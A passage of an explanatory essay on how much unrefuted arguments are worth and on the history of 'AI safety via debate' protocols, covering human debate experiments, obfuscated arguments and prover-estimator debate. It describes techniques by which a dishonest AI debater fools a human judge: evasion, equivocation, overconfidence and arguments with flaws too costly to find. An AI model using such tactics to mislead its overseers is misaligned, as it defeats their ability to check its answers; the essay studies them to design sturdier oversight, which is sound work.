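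RationalDino replied that approximate updating is fast when no belief in the network has a probability near 0 or 1, and that the difficulty comes from having two mutually exclusive belief systems. The first point weakens the example, because a sensible reader would rarely be completely certain about a newspaper or a story. Another commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the network and a proof, and the essay contains neither.

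The claim about uncomputability also fails as stated, because Demski's argument needs infinitely many sentences and newspapers print only finitely many. For any finite list of mathematical questions, some program prints the right answers, even if nobody knows which program it is.

A better example comes from work on how people learn from each other's opinions. In *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018) study ideal reasoners who each receive a private hint about a question. These reasoners repeatedly tell their neighbours which answer they think most likely, and update on what they hear. If Bob recommends a restaurant on Tuesday, Ann has to consider whether he has eaten there or is only repeating what he heard on Monday, perhaps from her.

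Hązła and colleagues prove that working out what to say next is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. It is just as hard to tell whether an agent should be almost certain of one answer or almost certain of another. Economists had often called these calculations difficult, but nobody had proved it.

This comes closer to what Demski lacked, because the number of people is finite and the difficulty lies in working out why someone said what they said. But it is still a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that ordinary groups of friends face hard cases. The model also doesn't include anyone trying to persuade anyone else.

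People can also disagree about the news when no hard computation is involved. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2023) models people who judge a source's accuracy by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can cause large differences in which sources they trust.

Suppose two newspapers contradict each other on many stories, and each is right half the time. A reader thinks her own judgement is unbiased and right 55% of the time. If she were correct about this, she would agree with each paper on half of these stories. But she leans slightly to the left, and agrees with the left-wing paper on 52% of them. By her assumptions, she should agree with a paper that is right on a fraction $a$ of the stories $0.55a+0.45(1-a)$ of the time, which equals 52% when $a$ is 70%. She concludes that the left-wing paper is right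 70% of the time and the right-wing one 30%. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreements can be about as large when people see diverse sources as when they see only sources on their own side.

### How much an unrefuted argument is worth

A bounded listener can ask how often arguments like this one turn up for true claims and how often for false ones, without reconstructing the speaker's whole rule for selecting arguments. Schwarz thinks that without a good model of people with limited reasoning, it is hard to say how they should respond to evidence about their own mistakes. Even without such a model, a listener can start by counting how often she has been fooled.

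Suppose a listener has read an argument carefully and found no flaw. She knows from experience that she finds no flaw in 95% of arguments for true claims of this kind and 90% of arguments for false ones. Finding no flaw should therefore multiply her odds on the claim by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If she was 50% sure before, she should now be 51.4% sure. The table shows how this result changes with the percentage of arguments for false claims in which she finds no flaw, keeping the percentage for true claims at 95%.

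| False claims in which she finds no flaw | Her belief if she finds no flaw | Her belief if she finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 30% | 76% | 7% |
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

A reader who mistakenly behaves as if the first row applied when the last one does becomes 95% confident in nearly every claim that comes with a long and careful argument, whether or not the claim is true. In the last row, finding a flaw is much stronger evidence than not finding one, although she finds one in only 7.5% of arguments.

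At these rates, it would take 41 independent, unrefuted arguments to raise her confidence from 50% to 90%. Arguments by the same author are seldom independent, because if she misses a kind of mistake in one, she is likely to miss it in another.

A speaker with many arguments to choose from can also make a good test nearly useless, as the arguer with forty signs could. Suppose the listener fails to refute an average argument 60% of the time if its claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so an unrefuted argument triples the odds that the claim is true. If the speaker drafts ten independent arguments, tries them on someone who reasons just as she does, and shows her one that person couldn't refute, he can find such an argument at least 99.9% of the time for a true claim and 89% of the time for a false one. Her confidence should then rise only from 50% to 53%. To allow for his selection,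 she needs to know roughly how many drafts he tried, but not everything he might say.

The percentages have to come from cases in which the truth eventually came out, and many subjects have few of those. Incompatible theories can provide some evidence instead. If at most one of five theories can be true and a reader finds all five convincing, then at least four false theories have convinced her. Even without knowing which ones are false, she can see that finding a theory convincing is weak evidence for it in this subject.

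### Declining to be moved by arguments

Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, describes something like this happening to him. He read Immanuel Velikovsky's theories, which rewrite ancient history, and found them convincing. He then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians, whose theories contradicted Velikovsky's and each other's, also convinced him.

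Alexander decided to ignore how convincing arguments on this subject sounded and go with the experts. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" for the state of an animal that has stopped trying to escape because nothing it did ever worked. Alexander thinks the epistemic version, in which a person stops being moved by convincing arguments, is often correct by Bayes' rule. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and hearing a convincing argument shouldn't change the odds that its conclusion is true.

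Alexander begins with a friend in business who complained that he couldn't find job applicants with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend thought people should accept the conclusion of a valid argument, however unpopular or inconvenient. His complaint illustrates the drawback of Alexander's policy, which is that people who ignore arguments also ignore the sound ones.

The size of the loss depends on the error rates and the stakes. Imagine 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are true, and a reader who finds no flaw in the arguments for 95% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. That leaves 95 true claims and 810 false ones that she can't refute. If she believes them all, she ends up with 810 false beliefs, and if she believes none, she misses 95 truths. Believing them all is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true belief is more than about eight and a half times the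 harm of a false one. That might hold for quick experiments, where a false lead wastes an afternoon and a true one makes a career, but it seems less likely to hold for joining a cult.

Now suppose that only 5% of false claims get past her. She finds no flaw in 95 true claims and 45 false ones, so if she ignores them all, she loses more than two truths for every error she avoids. The policy therefore suits subjects in which she knows she has been fooled, but it would be a bad policy for an engineer checking calculations in her own field. Nobody has time to become competent in every subject, so most people probably need the policy in some subjects.

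Ignoring all arguments also has a drawback that these figures don't include. The reader keeps whatever she already believed, including things she picked up from an earlier speaker who was no more reliable. If she ignores refutations too, she loses the strongest evidence in the last row of the table, where finding a flaw halves the odds.

She would do better if a rival could point out the mistake in two-thirds of the false arguments that now fool her, without talking her out of any true ones. The share of false arguments that fooled her would drop from 90% to 30%, and an argument that still convinced her would raise her confidence from 50% to 76%. In 2018, AI researchers proposed training a second AI system to act as this rival.

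## AI debate and arguments with a hidden flaw, 2018 to 2020

Developers often train an AI system by asking people to rate its answers and rewarding it for high ratings. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second system point out what the raters would otherwise miss.

In AI debate, two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and a win for one is a loss for the other. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a wrong one. If the method works, the systems learn to answer honestly, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

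Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says Bali won't work because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare beaches and climates, because the debaters have reduced the question to how long a passport takes. If Alice switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob had a good enough counter to Alaska.

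Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others, though they support it with a result from complexity theory.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

In the theoretical version, a polynomial-time algorithm plays the judge. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether Alice can force a win in a game of two moves, which can go as follows:

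- Alice goes left.
  - Bob goes left, and Alice wins.
  - Bob goes right, and Bob wins.
- Alice goes right.
  - Bob goes left, and Alice wins.
  - Bob goes right, and Alice wins.

Alice says she can force a win and Bob says she can't, so they play. Alice goes right and wins whatever Bob does. If one of the two endings after "right" had been a win for Bob, he would have had a winning reply to either opening and would have won the game. With perfect play, the debater who told the truth wins. The judge looks at only one of the four endings. In a game of a hundred moves, he would still look at only one ending out of about $10^{30}$.

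Every PSPACE question can be rewritten as a two-player game with a polynomial number of alternating moves and a final position that a polynomial-time algorithm can score. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any PSPACE question by watching two perfect debaters play the game. Working alone, the judge could answer only questions in P. With a single adviser whose solutions the judge could check, the judge could also answer questions in NP.

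Counting primes shows how this works for a question that doesn't look like a game. Alice claims there are nine primes up to 20, but there are eight. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are five up to 10 and four above. Bob challenges the five. She splits it into three up to 5 and two from 6 to 10, and he challenges the two. She says there is one from 6 to 8 and one from 9 to 10. He challenges the second claim, and she has to say that 9 is prime. The judge checks that one number and Alice loses. The same debate takes about a hundred rounds for numbers of up to a hundred binary digits.

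But Bob has to know each time which half contains the mistake. That is easy when the numbers only go up to 20. For numbers with $n$ binary digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps, which is too many to carry out when $n$ is a few hundred. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can find any flaw that exists. Irving and colleagues list this assumption among the simplifications that a better theory should remove.

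They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each named a digit in advance and then took turns revealing pixels. The judge chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar could change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games and 59.7% of the four-pixel games.

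This experiment provides little evidence about flaws that are hard to find, because the players couldn't lie about a pixel and a search program with full access to the judge tried thousands of continuations before each move.

### Debates about icebergs

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI researchers tried debate with people in all the roles, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Two debaters who understood the physics argued about a question from the book *Thinking Physics*, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one, before a judge who knew much less physics.

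One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. The team liked questions that need little mathematics but confuse intelligent people, and that have no single decisive argument for the right answer.

The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Their first judges, hired online, rushed through the task. But the debates didn't work reliably even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them.

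In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could avoid the weak part of his argument. He ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. When the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections he had answered.

The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. Each debater makes a short argument of a few claims and objects to claims in the other's argument. One disputed claim then becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This forces the debaters to focus on a single point, as the prime-counting debate does.

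Someone has to choose which claim to pursue. The judge would only be guessing, but a dishonest debater might keep returning to the same pointless question. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes explained that the solution is to deduct a small part of a debater's score for each choice they make. Suppose a win earns ten points and each choice loses one. An honest debater who needs four choices to expose a lie still gains six points. If her own argument is sound, an opponent who keeps attacking it loses points and never finds a flaw that would win them back.

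By December 2020, the rules also covered some subtler tricks. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes arguments that mislead through their selection of claims, even though every claim is true. Because no single claim is open to attack, the rules let debaters argue about which answer the round's claims support when taken together.

Another trick was overconfidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the answer that turned out to be correct, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a score based on the logarithm of the probability each debater gave to the correct answer. Using logarithms to base 2, the dishonest debater scores about 0.03 points more than the honest one in each of the 98 cases but about 7.6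 points less in each of the other two, and so has the lower total.

### Asking a copy what it meant

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and air together, whose displacement doesn't increase, or only the ice, whose displacement does increase but doesn't make the water spill. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to someone who already found displacement confusing.

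The team responded with cross-examination, in which the system saves a copy of the AI debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now under attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. If the copies say it doesn't, she attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they say it does, she attacks the claim that displacement increases. If they give different answers, she shows the judge the contradiction.

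In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems for which an exponential-time algorithm can check a proposed solution. Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to the details of an argument far too long for the judge to read. The theorem behind this result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The team could not save a copy of a human debater, so it tried replaying part of the debate instead. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debaters went back to the point where the disputed term first appeared and replayed the debate from there with that answer fixed. The team also considered using pairs of debaters, in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the question.

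### The flaw nobody could find

One trick still worked after all these changes. It came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. Barnes and colleagues report that she was confident the distances would be equal if the water lost no energy, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle (faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure) to argue that one pipe would squirt further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake, even though she knew everything her opponent knew.

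Barnes and Christiano later called this an obfuscated argument. They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number $N$ that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that $N$ isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find.

Suppose the dishonest debater claims that $N$ is prime. If $N$ had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, so he only has to claim that there is no factor between 2 and $\sqrt N$. He divides this range into 1,024 parts, choosing the boundaries so that each part seems equally likely to contain the factor. His argument consists of 1,024 claims:

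- There is no factor in part 1.
- There is no factor in part 2.
- The list continues in the same way up to part 1,024.

If all these claims are true, $N$ is prime. In fact 1,023 of them are true and one is false.

The honest debater knows that one of the 1,024 parts is false, because she has run the test. She must say whether the mistake is in parts 1 to 512 or in parts 513 to 1,024. She doesn't know, so she guesses, and then guesses again about the half she chose. After ten rounds one part is left, and the chance that it is the false one is 1 in 1,024. This part still contains around $10^{305}$ numbers, so it takes about another thousand rounds of guessing to reach a single number that the judge can try dividing into $N$. The chance that this number is a factor is less than one in $10^{300}$. If it is not a factor, the judge finds that the dishonest debater's last claim is true.

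Thinking harder won't help the debater unless she can factor $N$. If she could reliably choose the correct half, about 1,024 such choices would lead her to a factor.

Cross-examination doesn't help either, because the dishonest debater's claims are clear and all its copies give the same answers. Irving and colleagues had suggested letting each debater read the other's internal calculations, which would expose deliberate lies. A buyer who could read the mind of the seller of booby-trapped loan products would have found the lemons, because the seller knew where he had put them. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is, so reading its calculations would show only that it doesn't believe its conclusion, which the honest debater already knew.

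Checking whether $N$ is prime takes little computation, but finding the mistake in this particular argument that $N$ is prime takes too much. The example therefore also differs from cases in which the claim itself is infeasible to verify.

### What a coherent judge learns

Suppose the judge starts out 50% sure that $N$ is prime and has a machine that can search one whole part for factors. The honest debater picks a part at random, and the machine finds nothing. This result is almost as likely if $N$ isn't prime as if it is, so the judge's probability that $N$ is prime rises only from 50% to 50.02%. He has handled the evidence correctly, but this small change is in the wrong direction.

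The honest debater's probabilities are coherent with respect to propositional logic, though they may look odd. She assigns a 99.9% chance to each of the 1,024 claims and a 0% chance to their conjunction. If the judge adopts her 99.9% for each claim, coherence allows him any probability from 0 to 99.9% that they are all true. The probability would be 37% if mistakes in different parts were independent, but they aren't. To know how the claims depend on each other, he would already have to know whether $N$ is prime.

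Barnes and Christiano's rules let the honest debater state the dependence. She can say that the lower half of the range has a 50% chance of containing no factor, and that if it contains none, the upper half certainly contains one. Her opponent says that neither half contains a factor. They now disagree as sharply as possible, but the judge still cannot check any of their claims.

The judge also can't learn much from the debaters' complaints about each other, because both make the same one. The honest debater says her opponent's argument contains a mistake that she can't find, and her opponent says the same about her proof that the primality test works. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that a dishonest debater can use obfuscated arguments to force a draw in this way. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about draws as much as losses, because debate is useless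 for training if it always ends in a draw.

A judge who assumes that the honest debater would have found any mistake does much worse. He takes her failure to find one as proof that there isn't one, and becomes certain that $N$ is prime.

### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can argue for any false claim $F$ without using a famous factoring problem. He picks a statement $A$ that seems as likely to be true as false, then argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, $B$ and $C$. He is now making four claims, and the table shows which one is false in each case.

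| What happens to be true | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| $A$ and $C$ | $C$ implies that $A$ implies $F$ |
| $A$ but not $C$ | If $C$ implies that $A$ implies $F$, then $A$ implies $F$ |
| $B$ but not $A$ | $B$ implies $A$ |
| Neither $A$ nor $B$ | If $B$ implies $A$, then $A$ is true |

If the three statements are like independent coin tosses to the debaters, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and each is 99.9% likely to be true.

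In an ordinary debate, the debater picks sub-claims that sound relevant, are probably true if his answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, he will either be defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

A debater can hide small errors in much the same way. Suppose debaters can count primes exactly in short ranges but only estimate them in long ones, and the dishonest debater claims eight too many primes in a long range. Each time he splits a range in half, he slightly adjusts his best estimates for the halves so that they add up to his claim for the whole. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 possible short ranges. If about eight of their counts are wrong, an opponent who picks a half at random each round reaches a wrong count less than 1% of the time.

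Barnes and Christiano thought they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. Their evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that such arguments are possible. Barnes told Filan that they hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could become good at writing them with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Irving and others had known for some time that perfect play could require too much computation. The new observation in 2020 was that dishonest debaters could exploit this in ordinary language, without relying on a known hard problem.

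### Rules that would reject true arguments

The factoring argument would be fairly easy to ban. The honest debater could explain that her proof of the primality test is short enough that any mistake could be found, whereas finding a factor is known to be hard. Her opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be some evidence that the proof is correct. Barnes and Christiano agree that this example probably wouldn't defeat a real debate. They looked for a similar way to recognise the physics arguments and didn't find one.

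A judge who rejected every long argument that a single mistake would ruin would lose correct answers along with false ones, because honest arguments about physics are often like this too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two such arguments for comparison. In the one about icebergs, they had made more than twenty claims and finished only one branch. The judge also often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point before he could favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of a layperson.

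The judge could instead reject arguments that aren't the debater's real reason for believing the conclusion. This would rule out the dishonest debater's argument, since he certainly didn't reach his view by dividing the problem into a thousand pieces. But it would also rule out much of what experts can teach other people. A physicist may see at a glance that an energy calculation will work because she has solved hundreds of similar problems. To convince a layperson, she has to give a long series of steps that she never went through herself.

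The judge could instead believe a debater who says that the other's argument contains a flaw but can't find it. This would keep the judge from wrongly accepting that $N$ is prime, but a dishonest debater could then defeat any long and correct proof by saying the same thing. Mathematicians have sometimes accepted faulty proofs for years, so the complaint wouldn't be absurd.

A reader of the post suggested a second debate about whether the argument looks deliberately obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be just as hard to explain. After working through many physics problems, she may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner. The judge can't check that feeling, and her opponent can claim to feel the opposite.

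Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole arguments in advance and then quote from each other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write down. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate in this form can settle only problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may also toss coins. Theorists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE. The proposal would exclude correct conclusions whose only arguments in simple steps are exponentially long, which debate was supposed to make checkable.

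Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. This is possible if the argument is small enough for the judge to check nearly all of it, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion fails only if many of its steps are wrong. The judge has to check 922 of 1,024 claims to have a 90% chance of finding a single false one. If the conclusion could fail only when at least a hundred claims were false, 23 checks would be enough.

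Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind. A person can often be rightly 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned from millions of examples. Barnes and Christiano began looking for ways to check what such systems learn from data without relying on debate.

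### The same problem without an opponent

Christiano had also worked on iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. The developers train the system to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with harder questions. Irving and colleagues describe debate and amplification as closely related, since PSPACE can be defined either by games of polynomial length or by splitting questions to a polynomial depth.

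Amplification has no dishonest debater, but the person can accidentally choose a bad decomposition of the question. Suppose someone who wants to know whether $N$ is prime splits the range of possible factors into 1,024 parts and asks the system whether each part contains a factor. The system's best guess is "no" every time, and it is right 1,023 times. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that $N$ is prime, and the developers then train the system to give that answer.

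Asking about the primality test would have led to the right answer. A discussion under the post explained that a bad decomposition includes questions the system can't answer, and that nobody can always tell it from a good one without working through the whole tree. The person could ask the system how confident it is in each answer, but it might report 99.9% for the steps of a flawed argument and a sound one alike.

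Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but that an honest opponent can beat only by solving an intractable problem. From 2023, researchers designed new debate rules meant to let the honest debater win without much more computation than the dishonest one.

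## Debate rules for debaters with limited computation, 2023 to 2025

The 2018 theorems assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could find any flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) drop this assumption for the honest debater only. The honest debater must win with little more work than it takes to answer the question, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

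| Participant | Work allowed on a question that takes $T$ steps to answer |
|---|---|
| Honest debater | About $T\log T$ steps |
| Dishonest debater | No limit |
| Judge | A fixed number of questions to people, however large $T$ is |

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their part cheaply.

Some of the $T$ steps may require human judgment, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The model represents this judgment as a black box, the human-judgment oracle. The debaters can consult it freely, on the assumption that a trained AI system can predict what people would say. Only the judge's questions to the oracle go to real people.

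### Checking a single step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She plans to search for studies, discard any with clear flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their figures. Alice, an AI system, carries out the plan and writes down every step. Bob, a second system, repeats the work and may name one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. Otherwise, Alice wins.

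If Alice's final answer is wrong, some line of her record doesn't follow from the lines before it, and Bob finds that line by redoing her work. If every line is right, any line Bob names will pass the check. Extra computing power therefore doesn't help a dishonest debater in either role.

The judge reads only the disputed line and the few earlier lines it depends on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the judge reads everything the debaters say. Alice describes the state of the computation at its halfway point, and Bob, who can run either half himself, says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this on that half, and about twenty rounds reduce a million steps to one.

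This could make it much cheaper to train a system to draft contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. Developers would show a rater a few disputed sentences instead of paying lawyers to read each contract in full. After training, the two systems keep debating without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

### When raters disagree

People disagree about what counts as a clear flaw, so in the more realistic version the oracle answers "yes" with some probability. Alice now states the probability that a rater would call a particular study flawed, for instance 75%.

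The computation can't continue without a definite answer, and Alice mustn't be free to choose the one that suits her. So each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If either debater chose at random, the result is random. If the result is 0.75 or less, the computation continues as if the study were flawed. Bob can stop the debate at any step to dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 75%.

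But errors too small for the judge to notice can add up. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if raters approve all 1,000 of its clauses, one rater per clause. If each rater approves with probability 99.99%, the contract passes 90% of the time, but at 99.9% it passes only 37% of the time. Alice could reverse the likely outcome by misstating every probability by 0.09 percentage points, and the judge would need a huge number of ratings to show that any one figure was wrong.

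The theorem therefore covers only computations whose results don't depend too delicately on single judgments. If $\mathcal O$ is the true oracle and $\mathcal O'$ is any other, there must be a number $K$ such that

$$\bigl|P(\text{yes with }\mathcal O)-P(\text{yes with }\mathcal O')\bigr|\;<\;K\times(\text{largest difference in any single judgment})$$

In the contract example, $K$ is at least about 600. It is much smaller if a majority of 1,000 judgments decides the matter and each is 70% likely to be favourable, because lowering all of those probabilities by 0.09 points would barely change the outcome.

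The number of ratings the judge needs grows with $K^2$, because measuring a probability to within $1/K$ takes roughly $K^2$ ratings. For a computation of $T$ steps, the protocol therefore saves human effort only when $K$ is well below $\sqrt T$, but $K$ can be as large as $T$.

The theorem shows that the number of ratings stops growing with the length of the task, but it doesn't show that collecting that many is practical. With the constants in the published protocol and $K$ equal to 1, the judge tests Alice's figure to within 0.17 percentage points and collects nearly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Careful engineering could surely lower this number, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

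### Why the full argument keeps obfuscation out

The 2023 protocol prevents obfuscated arguments by requiring debaters to argue in enough detail that people can check each step.

The number $N$ in the factoring example has 617 digits. If the agreed method is a fast primality test, the record consists of a few thousand multiplications of large numbers, and Bob can redo them all. A dishonest Alice who wanted to search for factors instead would have to write out more than $10^{300}$ divisions. She can't just write "there is no factor in part 1", because a person can't check that in one step.

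The same rule applies to the honest debater, who also has to carry out the whole computation. For a long piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer in advance any objection Bob might raise. She cannot establish some true claims at all, because an argument for them in steps that people could check would be too long to produce.

The protocol can also handle questions that come without a plan. Alice then proposes one, justifies it and carries it out, and Bob may attack any of these steps. The theorem counts only the work she does after she has a plan, so it doesn't guarantee that she can find a good one with little computation.

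Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters predict human judgment very accurately on every question. They leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough, and whether debate can work when people reliably give wrong answers to some questions.

Researchers want to restore the shorter kind of debate, in which the debaters follow one branch of an argument without writing out the rest. One idea was to let Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. For example, he multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Since he knows the answer, he can catch her bluffing. But he needs test questions that she can't tell from the real one, and for some problems it is infeasible to produce a question together with its answer.

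### Why human judgment has to stay a black box

Complexity theorists already had ways for a weak judge to check a powerful adviser without an opponent. The best known is the theorem that IP equals PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992. It shows that an adviser with unlimited computing power can convince a polynomial-time judge of the right answer to any PSPACE problem by answering randomly chosen follow-up questions. The PCP theorem lets a judge test a specially encoded proof by reading three bits of it.

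These methods need an exact mathematical definition of every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both theorems are false for computations that can consult a black box. Developers can use human judgment only as a black box. They can ask people whether a clause is ambiguous, but they can't write down the rule people use to decide.

Shamir's proof turns the computation into equations over numbers and tests them at values that don't correspond to any real situation. This fails when a person must supply the answers, because they can judge clause 3 and clause 4 but not a point two-fifths of the way between them.

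A competing debater can show the judge where an error is. Suppose an adviser claims that people would approve every one of a million clauses, when they would reject one. A judge who can ask people about ten clauses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking the bad one, and the adviser won't point it out. An opponent can name the clause, and the judge can then settle the dispute with a single question.

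Developers could replace the people with a trained model whose calculations are fully known. The older theorems would then apply again, but the judge would be verifying what the model predicts people would say, so the check would not catch any mistakes in the model.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to protocols with one adviser and extends them to computations that consult an oracle. This extension is consistent with the earlier negative results, because a theorem can fail for black boxes in general while protocols still exist for particular kinds of computation.

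### Making the prover point to the error

In June 2025 the same three researchers published prover-estimator debate, a protocol that follows a single branch again. Under the older rules, Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and Bob has to say which one is false. Under the new rules, Bob (the estimator) only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice (the prover) has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong and in which direction.

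The first version had an error in its main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues set out the debate as follows:

1. Alice answers a question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns an initial reward in proportion to the probability he gives her answer.
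2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false sub-claims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from his old one in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
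5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the next round is about that sub-claim and Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, people judge the remaining claim, and Alice wins or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from their answer.

Whatever Alice earns, Bob loses. The stakes grow from round to round, so the comparison with human judgment counts for most. (In steps 1 and 4, the actual rules draw answers at random from Bob's probabilities, which gives the same rewards on average.)

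### How an estimator survives a flaw he can't find

Suppose Alice claims that the 617-digit number $N$ is prime. Bob has run the fast test, so he gives her claim a probability of 0%, and Alice's initial reward is zero. She says his figure is too low, splits the range of possible factors into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither contains a factor.

Bob can answer without knowing which half contains the factor. He says that exactly one half contains it and that each is equally likely. This implies a 0% probability that $N$ is prime, which matches his earlier answer, so Alice earns nothing. She then picks the lower half, which Bob has given a 50% chance of containing no factor, and again says his probability is too low. She is right half the time, so on average she gains nothing here either.

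As the range keeps halving, Bob's probability that the current part has no factor rises to 75%, then 87.5%, and reaches 99.9% after ten splits. If a machine then searches the remaining part, Alice gains about 0.001 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses about 0.999 in the other, so her average is still zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have lost all but one of those 1,024 debates.

In 2020, the honest debater held the same beliefs, but the judge had no way to check them. The judge no longer has to check them, because Alice earns nothing from her false argument unless she can show that the beliefs are wrong.

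Bob's probabilities are easy to work out here because the parts are all alike. For the general case, the proof uses an idea like the one behind logical induction, with Alice as the trader. Bob corrects his probabilities whenever a strategy Alice can compute would profit from an error in them, until no strategy she can compute makes a noticeable profit on average. He may still not know which sub-claim is false.

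Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob needs only a limited number of corrections, however many strategies his opponent can choose from. With three sub-claims and an allowed gain of 5%, the limit is 28,800 corrections.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each correction depends on knowing the true answers. It proves that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training would have to find him another way.

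A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Geoffrey Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have access to the same knowledge and methods. If Bob is a similar model and can see Alice's reasoning or her information, Irving thinks she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If she is a much stronger model, the guarantee no longer holds. The same problem arises with the booby-trapped loan pools, where the seller knew which loans were bad and the buyer couldn't find out.

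### Stable decompositions

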